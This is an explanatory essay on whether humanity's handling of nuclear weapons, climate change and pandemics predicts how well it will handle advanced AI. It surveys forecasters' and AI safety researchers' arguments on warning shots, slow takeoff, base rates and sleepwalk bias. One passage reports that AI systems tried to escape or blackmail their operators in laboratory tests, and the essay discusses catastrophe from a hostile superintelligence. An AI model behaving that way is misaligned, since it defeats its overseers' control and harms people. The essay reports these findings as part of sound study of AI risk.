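# Does humanity's record on nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics predict how well it will handle advanced AI?

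## The question and where it came from

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most important work, including AI research. Forecasts about it involve a technical question, how such systems will behave, and a human one, whether governments, companies and the people who run them will take sensible precautions early enough. Nobody has handled advanced AI before, so people who try to forecast the human response often look at older dangers, usually nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. Humanity's *track record* is how human institutions have handled hazards like these, which could harm much of the world.

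The simplest form of the argument is that institutions handled the earlier hazards badly, so they will probably handle advanced AI badly too. The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor made nearly the same argument on the programme *Philosophy Talk*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, quoted it in *Elites and AI* (2013). Taylor said that nuclear technology arrived in wartime, when the odds of people using it well were low. He expected superhuman AI to arrive in a world where "we make a mess out of everything", so he thought people would probably handle AI badly as well.

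The inference has three steps:

1. Institutions handled the earlier hazards badly.
2. The way they handled those hazards is a fair guide to how they will handle advanced AI.
3. The record adds something to what people can learn by looking at AI directly: its makers, their incentives, the rules that governments have or have not passed.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they might think that governments botched climate policy but that it has very little in common with AI policy. The claim that the record adds something is the easiest to overlook, because even if the record is bad and relevant, a well-informed observer may learn nothing new from it.

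### Base rates, reference classes and likelihood ratios

A family hires a builder to renovate their kitchen and wants to know the chance that the work will run late. Twelve of the builder's last twenty jobs ran late, so a natural starting estimate is 60%. This is a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. The set is called the *reference class*, and choosing a different one can change the base rate. Only five of the twenty jobs were kitchens, and one of those ran late, so counting only kitchens gives a starting estimate of 20%. Neither choice is a mistake, because the full set has more cases but the kitchens are more like the planned job.

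On the first morning the builder turns up without the tiles. Suppose this happens on 40% of the jobs that end late and on 10% of the jobs that end on time. The *likelihood ratio* is then 4, meaning the tiles are four times as likely to be missing if the job is going to run late as if it is not. The family updates by multiplying its starting odds by 4, so odds of 60 to 40 become 6 to 1, or about 86%. The family that started from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, sees the same missing tiles and ends at even odds.

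Humanity's record on nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics is less useful for predicting how it will handle advanced AI now that we can observe its response to AI directly. The record might still help predict later stages, which nobody has seen yet. But much of what it predicted is already visible in how humanity has handled AI so far, so treating the two as separate evidence counts the same fact twice.

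Arguments about the record tend to confuse how well people handled a hazard with whether disaster followed. In the kitchen example, a builder who leaves a live wire hanging for a week has done the job badly even if nobody touches it. Here, people handled a hazard *well* if those able to act took known precautions, in time and in proportion to the danger, and *badly* if they did not. Much of the difficulty in judging the record comes from *near misses*, events that could have led to disaster but did not. A near miss can be evidence of carelessness or of a safeguard that worked.

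### Muehlhauser's question

The worry is older than the AI safety field. Einstein compared technological progress to an axe in the hand of a pathological criminal. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that people had often been dishonest with themselves and each other about the nuclear threat, and that this "does not bode well" for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. But he found one hopeful precedent in the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

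The question became a research topic in 2013, when *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) asked whether the world could trust its top decision-makers with human-level AI if nobody made the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. The answer mattered to organisations like MIRI because extra work on AI risk would achieve little if elites were going to do nearly everything right anyway.

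He gave four reasons for concern: otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety; many people who had believed that AI was around the corner had not taken safety very seriously; elites had failed to deal wisely with the 2008 financial crisis, climate change, the Iraq War and other matters; and AI might arrive rather suddenly, leaving little time to prepare. Only the third reason comes from the track record and the others concern AI itself, so even at the start the record was just one part of the pessimistic case.

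Muehlhauser then set out a case for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and added that Shulman might not endorse the details. The argument turns on warning:

- If visible signals precede AI, elites are likely to take safety measures.
- Visible signals probably will precede it.
- So elites will probably take safety measures.
- If they do, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

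The opening claim rests partly on the track record, since governments took effective measures against asteroid risk and spend heavily on climate change. Selfishness also helps more than it does with climate change, because AI endangers the decision-makers and their own families. Three points support the claim about visible signals. New ideas in AI often take years of tweaking to pay off, performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and researchers could chart how good AI systems were becoming at improving themselves. The last claim has the most varied support. Leaders can find the best expert opinion with simple guides such as Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build may be ones whose behaviour their makers can readily adjust. Early AIs could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races need not be insurmountable.

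Muehlhauser called this a rough argument and noted that it is not deductively valid. Its steps are only likely to hold, so the argument gets weaker with each one added. For illustration, if each of the three uncertain steps had an 80% chance of holding, all three would hold about 51% of the time.

He was not very comforted, and he objected to every step in the argument. He argued that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would come without visible signals at more than 10%, and he expected any safety measures elites did take to fall short. In the sequel, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not".

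Others were more hopeful. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, told Taylor that the comparison with the bomb missed a difference in incentives, because somebody would have profited if Germany had built the bomb and conquered the world, but nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been surprised by how well people avert bad outcomes. The world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, and people had used only two. But in the comments under Muehlhauser's original post, Sinick called the absence of nuclear war "only one input" and said that the AI situation needed its own analysis.

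MIRI then asked Sinick to look at past cases, and MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reported the first results. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with broadly human-level abilities.) The work amounts to an attempt to choose a reference class on purpose. Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six features that would make a past case a good analogy:

- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time;
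- the world has very limited experience with it;
- a good outcome may require difficult global coordination;
- adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Climate change did poorly on this test because its harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers much less personal reason to act, and because MIRI judged the expected damage far smaller than that from AI. The 2008 financial crisis did better, since it hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many in power. Policy-makers still failed to see it coming and coordinate against it. Sinick blamed overconfidence, neglect of unlikely but extreme outcomes, and the fact that no agency was responsible for some of the risks. He considered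 the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the idea that policy-makers would succeed with AI.

In his note on the Cuban missile crisis, Sinick judged the leaders' behavior separately from the outcome. Even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only about 1%, he wrote, their behavior was evidence against elites handling AI well, because the leaders had every personal reason to avoid such a war. MIRI warned that this was a guess from a shallow investigation, and drew no confident conclusions from any of the cases.

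### Two camps

Seven years later the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *How good is humanity at coordination?*, described how effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, react to the history of nuclear weapons. Some see a mess, with many near misses and reckless acts such as building the "dead hand", a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack had killed the leadership. Others point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that none has detonated by accident. They see this as the best possible outcome, and so presumably some evidence of competence. Shlegeris leans towards the first view. The two camps mostly accept the same facts but differ in whether they judge the handling or the outcome.

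He said that people who found the history reassuring tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, one that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, at 1–10%, while people in his own camp gave figures like 40–80%. He thought the camps were roughly equal in size among people working to prevent such catastrophes. These figures are his impression of his colleagues in July 2020, not survey results. They also cover the whole risk from AI, including the chance that the technical problem is very hard, so the gap between the camps does not measure the nuclear record's value as evidence.

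Most of the post is a dialogue between Shlegeris and a composite opponent. Shlegeris cites stories from *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's book about American nuclear war planning. The opponent distrusts stories, since someone will always say that things were a disaster, and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945: how many nuclear weapons will anyone use in an attack over the next fifty years, and how many people will they kill? The answer to both is zero. Shlegeris admits that he would have lost those bets, but thinks he would have won most bets on whether people would behave recklessly.

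The argument then turns to whether people take more care when more is at stake. The opponent can't think of anything very bad that failures of coordination have caused, so Shlegeris suggests climate change, state bioweapons programmes and the response to covid. The opponent answers that climate change will leave the world only a few percent worse off, and that people would do better on a problem with really big stakes. Shlegeris sees no reason to believe they would. To him, people seem to have handled nuclear weapons, where the stakes were enormous, no better than lesser problems. Poor performance on smaller hazards is weak evidence about AI if people take more care as danger rises, but otherwise those hazards are a fair sample.

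The opponent ends by criticizing Shlegeris for collecting the worst examples and making too little of the fact that things always seem to turn out okay, and suggests that he may just be confused about how dangerous those examples were. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that he mostly endorsed the opponent's side. He thinks the lack of really bad failures implies that some "filter" makes them unlikely, even though nobody knows what the filter is. That is a reasonable inference from a long run of good outcomes, but luck could produce the same run, and nobody can check whether an unidentified filter would work on AI. Shlegeris ended the dialogue by writing that he felt "very confused".

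### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since raised the question in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it". He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

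Amodei mentions the track record only briefly, as a reason for hope. He imagines that on each of thousands of worlds, a species faces the crises of industrialisation and nuclear weapons and, if it survives those, AI as its last and hardest challenge. He believes humanity can pass this test because in the darkest circumstances it tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs, "seemingly at the last minute". Joy had anticipated this kind of reassurance in 2000. He recalled Churchill's remark that Americans invariably do the right thing after they have examined every other alternative, and warned that with the new technologies, waiting that long might mean losing the chance to do it at all.

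Amodei's reasons for worry come mostly from AI itself. He wrote that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from it, and that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures that his company, Anthropic, had pushed for, such as export controls on chips. He is an interested party, since Anthropic is competing to build advanced AI and the controls would also hold back its foreign rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. Visible signals of the kind that the 2013 argument for hope relied on have clearly arrived. Muehlhauser also doubted whether those in charge would act on such signals and whether their actions would be enough, and those questions remain open.

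Amodei's position changed during the year. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", though he thought a slight slowdown was possible. On 12 September, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he called on the industry to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Anthropic said it would carry out one part of his plan alone, by giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work. The rest depends on rival companies coordinating and on democratic governments reaching some understanding with authoritarian ones.

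## The case that the record should lower expectations

The 2013 argument for hope relied on the assumption that decision-makers who saw danger coming would probably take safety measures. Pessimists mostly dispute this assumption, and since 2020 their main example has been COVID-19.

### COVID-19 and slow takeoff

AI researchers call the arrival of advanced AI a *takeoff*. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years and has visible effects along the way. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of about 3% a year, output takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than ordinary economic growth.

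Many researchers consider a slow takeoff safer because it leaves time to respond. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that institutions would use the time. In a slow takeoff, she wrote, society can learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. She argued that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

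Before COVID-19, governments had already dealt with SARS, a disease caused by a related virus that spread much less widely. But people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19, and governments failed to adapt what they had learned. General AI may also differ from weaker systems in ways that make the old precautions hard to reuse.

Experts had also warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most did not use that time to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. These precautions were cheap and the danger was easy to picture, so Krakovna took the failure as a bad sign for AI, whose dangers are less tangible.

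People were still calling Covid-19 "overblown" in March 2020, so any government that wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking panicky. Krakovna expected the same problem with AI. Sceptics could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI, and people asking for early action would keep looking like alarmists.

She concluded that unless more competent institutions are in place by the time general AI arrives, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. This takes away one reason for optimism but is not a prediction of disaster, and she called the post "fairly speculative". She also allowed that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might replace weak institutions with better ones, though it might also just produce chaos.

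Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff. The virus was irrelevant until early 2020 and then suddenly mattered everywhere, while in a slow takeoff AI systems gradually become more capable all over the world. He also expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars. With COVID-19, it took months of careful data analysis to establish that the disease was worse than seasonal flu.

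Krakovna partly agreed. She had first drafted the post with a takeoff lasting months in mind, and she now distinguished two kinds of evidence. How governments responded after the virus appeared is most relevant to a takeoff of that length, and how ready they were before 2020 is most relevant to a slow one. Governments had already seen smaller outbreaks of swine flu, bird flu and Ebola in the previous two decades, as another commenter pointed out. Krakovna agreed that AI would probably improve more gradually than a pandemic spreads, and that this was a reason for optimism.

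But she didn't think that visible economic effects would make people expect much more powerful systems. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she expected some people to start worrying and others to say that their own robot was not trying to take over the world. She thought the number of worried people would grow steadily and a consensus would come late.

Her concession means that the most vivid failures, those of February and March 2020, are weak evidence about how governments would handle a slow takeoff. The failure to prepare beforehand is still relevant. It is less dramatic, but it resembles the problem of advanced AI more closely, because governments would have to pay now for protection against something that experts have described but nobody has yet experienced.

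Rohin Shah objected that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for AI if decision-makers had several years. He had also argued that COVID-19 brought many new problems, but when another commenter pointed out that governments had failed at problems they already understood, he accepted that this did not explain the failure. The timing objection is good if institutions need a fixed number of weeks to react. Extra years help much less if institutions tend to wait until the harm reaches them, and the empty stockpiles suggest that at least some of the delay came from such waiting.

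When Krakovna reviewed the post after the Omicron variant had spread, she still endorsed it and added new examples, such as the British government delaying a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas". But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least at handling familiar kinds of warnings. Institutions might then learn from small AI disasters how to handle bigger ones. How much they learn would depend on how closely the bigger disasters resemble the small ones, which was the problem with the lessons of SARS.

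*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* extrapolates more moderately from the whole pandemic, predicting a muddled, middling result for AI, with partial fixes and no wise global agreement. A commenter objected that this result could be fatal. Half-measures against COVID-19 still saved lives because each precaution reduced the damage somewhat. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether half-measures against advanced AI would do the same.

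### The argument from an easier case

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, made a simpler argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). *Warning shots* are harmful events short of catastrophe that show a larger danger and could prompt action. In early 2021 Soares had advised effective altruists to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as a practice run for AI. He was thinking mainly of *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities such as spreading more easily. Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but the possibility alone seemed to him reason enough to stop the riskiest experiments. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed and that, despite "valiant effort", reformers had achieved "approximately nothing".

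His argument has four premises:

1. The pandemic was a warning shot about dangerous biological research. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
2. The world still came nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, or any better measure of similar ambition.
3. Restraining AI is much harder than restraining this research.
4. Institutions that fail at an easy task after a warning will probably fail at a harder one.

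It follows that a warning shot from AI probably won't lead governments to restrain AI.

Soares thought AI would be far harder for governments to restrain than the virus research. Governments often fund the virus research, and by his account it has little support beyond "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Huge economic interests favor rapid AI development, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is much more abstract than the argument that a virus could.

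The United States has now barred federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), so the claim that nothing happened is partly out of date. The rule came more than six years after the outbreak and falls well short of a global ban. It shows that restraint can follow a warning after a long delay, which is some comfort if people have that long to respond to AI.

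It's also debatable whether the pandemic was a clear warning about laboratories. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an event is more likely to alert society if it is timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. COVID-19 was sudden and visceral, but people experienced it as a disease, and many believed it had come from animals. Fabian Schimpf made a similar point in a comment on Soares's post, saying that a government that believes the virus had a natural origin doesn't think there has been a warning shot about research.

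Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against both natural and engineered viruses. He added that it takes little imagination to get from a virus that may have leaked from a lab to one that did, and far more to get from an accident with an early AI system to the danger of one much smarter than people. If governments couldn't make the first connection, he saw little reason to expect them to make the second.

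#### Can governments fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the only viable counterargument was that governments are big and strange, so they can be competent at one task and incompetent at an objectively easier one. He thought this left perhaps a 10% hope, and noted that COVID-19 was "just one example" and so not overwhelming evidence. He wanted to see the best cases of governments acting sensibly on something harder, and suggested the ban on biological weapons and the Y2K problem, a date fault that threatened computers at the turn of the millennium.

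Other commenters added the example of nuclear weapons, which spread slowly. Many countries had far stronger reasons to want the bomb than anyone has to want gain-of-function research, but few built it. One commenter replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had the power to pressure smaller states. That explains the success, but Kokotajlo's point still holds, since governments managed the harder task of limiting nuclear weapons and failed at the easier one of limiting gain-of-function research.

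A commenter called Vaniver replied that a government's failure at something that seems easy is evidence, though not proof, that it will fail at something that seems hard. The critic he was answering agreed that it was some evidence, but thought it far too weak to show that policy probably can't deliver what AI requires.

How weak this evidence is depends on whether competence is one general trait or many separate ones. For illustration, suppose that a world able to restrain AI would still have failed to ban risky virus research 50% of the time, and that a world unable to restrain AI would have failed 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8 in favour of pessimism, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the world could restrain AI would lower that to about 36%. If skill at one task is unrelated to skill at the other, both worlds would fail equally often and the pandemic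 would be no evidence about AI.

A defender of Soares gave a different answer. On this reading, Soares believes that handling advanced AI is harder than anything a government has achieved, including the better work on nuclear weapons, Y2K and asteroids, so his argument doesn't require that governments never do anything right. The defender argued that relying on governments would require signs that outsiders can get one to perform better than any government ever has, and that biological risk after COVID-19 was probably the best chance to find out whether they can.

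This defence answers the counterexamples, because past successes are irrelevant if AI requires more than any of them did. But most of the pessimism then comes from a view about how hard AI is to handle, which the record can't establish. Anyone who thinks modest rules would be enough has little reason to accept the conclusion. Soares mentioned people who think this and said he didn't really understand their view.

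He had more sympathy for the idea that good advice takes time to gain influence. Effective altruists had been working on pandemic policy for only a few years, and in twenty years they might hold senior positions. But he replied that anyone relying on this has to explain why reasonable voices should be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021, because people often believe their own side is about to become influential.

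The argument also covers only governments. Shah and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger said they had mainly hoped a warning shot would change what AI companies do. Thomas Larsen split this into steps. He gave less than a 10% chance that a warning shot would happen, about 80% that it would lead developers to spend more on alignment and be more careful, and about 70% that this would be enough, which comes to less than 6% overall. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought warning shots much more likely, at 75%, but gave only a 5% chance that a good response would make the difference between doom and survival. After allowing for whether anyone would have a plan and the influence to carry it out, his estimate was 0.66%. Both wrote quickly, and most of the gap between their estimates comes from their views about how hard alignment is.

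### Shared causes

In a comment on Soares's post, Michael Townsend suggested that a government's competence in any one field might be fairly arbitrary. He thought it would be more useful to study what makes governments competent or incompetent in general than to look for the field most like AI. Pessimists who take this approach argue that the causes of past failures are also at work in AI, so they don't need to count the failures.

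The kitchen example shows why this is stronger than a tally. The family's estimate depended on whether they counted all twenty of the builder's past jobs or only the kitchens. Suppose they learn that the builder never orders materials until the first morning, and that foreign materials take six weeks to arrive. Of the twelve past jobs that used foreign materials, eleven ran late, compared with one of the eight that used local materials. The on-time kitchens all had local tiles, and this family has chosen Italian ones. They should now put the chance of a delay at around 90%, and it hardly matters which set of jobs they count.

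Once the family knows the cause, they can tell which past cases are comparable, why some jobs went well, and what would change the forecast (ordering the tiles today). Counting hazards gives none of this, and the result depends on which cases are included. Nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, counted as failures, give three out of three, while adding the bans on biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals as successes gives three out of five.

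Pessimists most often blame the record on rivalry between nations. Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, writes that nuclear weapons will threaten humanity's existence for as long as nations compete for power in a zero-sum way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), blamed great-power competition for undermining cooperation on nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. The Bulletin publishes the Doomsday Clock to raise the alarm, so its statement is an expert judgement and not a test of competing explanations.

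Rivalry can also turn a warning into a reason to speed up. Jacob Cannell pointed out in a comment on Soares's post that governments eventually listened to the physicist Leo Szilard about the atomic bomb, after he recruited Einstein, and responded by building it. *People will try to make ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, predicts that people will likewise take most signs of danger as proof that their own side must build it first.

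Another cause is that companies can profit from activities that put everyone at risk. Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville, Anthony Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They suggested that AI companies could follow the fossil fuel industry, which played down the dangers of warming, and found that efforts to reduce a risk often depend on support from people who would lose by them. Anna Salamon's objection that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone only partly answers this point, because a company profits from every system it sells before then and can tell itself that another company will build the fatal one.

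Political horizons are also short. An official who pays for precautions bears the cost immediately, while the benefit comes only in a disaster that may never happen or may happen under a successor. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. Climate change has moved slowly, and action on it is still difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. This weakens Krakovna's hope of a timely consensus on AI, because even when agreement comes, it may not be enough. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nearly everyone in power seems to assume somebody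 else will solve the problem of AI.

Secrecy makes all of this worse, because outsiders can't respond to developments they don't know about. The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a significant probability to advanced AI arriving the same way, with little sign of it outside the project until the end. AI companies can also use a system internally for months before the public learns what it can do.

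The last cause is that the danger is unclear. Baum and colleagues noted that people's incentives affect how they see a risk, perhaps especially when its size is uncertain. They also noted that extreme severity may not be enough to make anyone act, which bears on Shlegeris's argument with his opponent about whether people take more care when more is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that warnings about AI will nearly always be ambiguous. AI systems had already tried to escape or blackmail their operators in laboratory tests, and people could reply that this was rare, contrived or role-play. Any accident that people survive will probably involve a fairly weak system, so it may lead to measures against the wrong thing. They cite the American response to the September 11 attacks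 as a precedent, since it included overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. They admit that a misdirected response could help if people in government were ready to use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

In his essay, Yudkowsky explains why such causes might outlast a warning. His *law of continued failure* holds that a country incompetent enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number is not competent enough to fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. The people and incentives that produced the mistake are still there the next day. Systems that learn from disasters are usually doing most things right already. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire, worked out the probable causes, and went on to land on the Moon six times. Under this law, institutions can improve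 gradually but should rarely become competent suddenly.

The causal argument names five causes but relies mainly on three hazards. Most of the causes were present in all three, so the failures can't show which causes mattered. To find out, we need cases where a cause was missing or weak. In a comment on Soares's post, Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and concluded that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Sotala remembered his examples as chemical weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. This supports the claim about private gain, though only as one person's memory of another's research.

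Rivalry between countries seems a weaker reason for low expectations. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies, but they still worked to stop other countries from getting the bomb because that made them both safer. A commenter on Soares's post guessed that a clear enough warning shot would give the United States and China the same kind of reason to discourage risky AI.

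## The case that the record is better than it looks

Pessimists attribute humanity's failures to causes such as rivalry between nations and short-term political thinking. Those causes were present throughout the twentieth century, yet civilisation survived. Optimists think this survival needs explaining as much as the failures do.

### The unseen filter

In a comment on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Rohin Shah agrees with pessimists that recklessness has been common and catastrophe rare. If the reckless acts had been as dangerous as they looked, he argues, some of them should have ended terribly by now, so he infers that something unidentified prevents the worst outcomes. Shlegeris sees no particular reason why laboratory accidents couldn't cause worse disasters than they have. Shah thinks there probably is a reason that nobody has found.

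Suppose the builder in the kitchen example has left a live wire hanging on each of twenty jobs and nobody has ever got a shock. If each wire had a 10% chance of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries in twenty jobs would be only about 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 82%. A record with no injuries is nearly seven times as likely at the lower risk, so a client who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 87% sure of the lower one. The client can conclude this without knowing why nobody was hurt, which could be because all the houses have circuit breakers.

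Humanity is still careless, though, and whatever has kept its mistakes from becoming catastrophes may not work against a different kind of danger. If people get more careful as a danger comes close, that may carry over to AI. If nuclear weapons were manageable because bomb-grade uranium is hard to make, that protection won't.

In the dialogue, Shlegeris tried to weigh the recklessness against the outcome. He thought that in 1945 he might have given a 30% chance to nobody firing a nuclear weapon. He would also have given 30% to various reckless acts that he thought an optimist would have put at 5%. Each of those acts that happened favours his view by 6 to 1, while the absence of nuclear war favours the optimist's view by only about 3 to 1, even if the optimist had been certain of it. His opponent doubted the 30% for nobody firing a nuclear weapon, because writers of the time such as Bertrand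 Russell seemed to think that outcome very unlikely, and Shlegeris accepted the criticism. The comparison also does little to weaken Shah's argument, because it tests whether people behave recklessly, which he can grant, and his filter concerns what happens after they do.

Shah said he would change his view substantially if COVID-19 turned out to be a failure of biosecurity, because the filter would then be much weaker than he had guessed. Shlegeris didn't see why, since accidental releases from state bioweapons programmes had already killed thousands of people and international rules had failed to control them. But thousands of deaths are compatible with a filter that stops accidents from growing, while millions would be hard to reconcile with one. Nobody has settled where the virus came from, so we don't yet know whether COVID-19 is evidence against the filter. Shah also volunteered the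 Second World War, which killed about 2% of humanity, as the strongest example against his position.

One commenter raised an *observer selection effect*: survivors always look back on a record without extinction, because nobody is left to record a disaster that kills everyone. Shah replied that the effect is small for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and that no human-caused disaster had killed that many. He granted that his position would be considerably weaker if most risks were all-or-nothing, but the commenter suspected that most risks so far had not been. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect a hostile superintelligence to leave no survivors. If they are right, a record of avoiding partial disasters is weaker evidence about AI.

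The same commenter pointed out that skill at poker will help a player win again, but a win last week may have been luck. Shah agreed, then considered a model in which coordination is hard, people have basically never managed it, and the lack of accidents so far is luck. He wrote that if he believed this, he would perhaps put existential risk at about 30%. That is between the figures Shlegeris gave for the two camps, so Shah's rough guess suggests that much of the gap comes from how each camp explains the past.

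### Sleepwalk bias

One candidate for the filter is that people act when a danger becomes pressing. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they see coming, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse and exhausted resources, and Y2K. He thought that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe was possible, and people avoided it through determination and ingenuity.

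Schubert gave two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people often fail to separate predictions from warnings. A prediction is what someone would bet on after taking people's likely reactions into account, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts.

A warning can give a much higher probability of disaster than a prediction does. Suppose engineers think a cracked dam has a 50% chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 1% chance if the owners do, and that the owners are 90% likely to repair it once they hear of the danger. The engineers would warn of a 50% chance of failure without repairs but predict a chance of about 6% overall (90% of 1% plus 10% of 50%). The dam will probably hold, and that wouldn't mean the engineers made a mistake.

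People might deliberately blur warnings about what will happen if nobody acts with forecasts that disaster is likely even after everyone has reacted. Everyone knows that somebody will do something about a serious danger, so the warnings are easy to dismiss. The forecasts are more alarming, and so more likely to provoke the reaction that makes them false. Schubert calls such predictions self-defeating.

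This makes it hard to learn from warnings that came to nothing. The dam may be standing because the owners repaired it or because the engineers were wrong about the cracks, and anyone who looks only at the dam afterwards can't tell which. Both explanations give some comfort about AI. If the old dangers were real and people dealt with them, institutions can respond. If the dangers were never serious, the record is evidence that forecasters exaggerate, not that governments are competent.

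Schubert also recognised a limit to this comfort. Optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can, because people who expect others to deal with a danger have less reason to deal with it themselves. He thought it would be dangerous to use the original idea as a reason to work less on existential risk. He acknowledged that people who study these risks may have thought about them enough to overcome the bias, or even to overcorrect for it.

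#### Disasters that people did sleepwalk into

A commenter answered with examples of the opposite mistake. The crisis of 1914 lasted more than a month, and diplomats still failed to prevent war. German generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again, but Hitler invaded the Soviet Union anyway. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, long enough to fill the lifeboats, but many left with empty places, and the ship carried too few. Before 2008, traders assumed they could safely be reckless because the monetary authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

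Schubert replied that he had never claimed people don't sleepwalk, only that on average people expect it more often than it happens. He also asked whether the commenter meant that the disasters had occurred or that people had wrongly expected someone to prevent them. Only the mistaken expectation shows the opposite bias. The traders of 2008 are a good example, because their confidence in the authorities helped to cause the crash.

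Another commenter cited a law proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert would not go that far, because sleepwalk bias is only one reason to think that forecasts are too gloomy, and stronger reasons on the other side could outweigh it. Forecasters who have corrected for the bias might still be too optimistic overall.

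He later guessed that forecasters go wrong by expecting roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, when it varies a lot with features of the hazard, such as how fast it arrives. So they sometimes expect too little of it, though more often too much. If he is right, looking carefully at each hazard is more useful than a general correction towards optimism.

### An inattentive humanity

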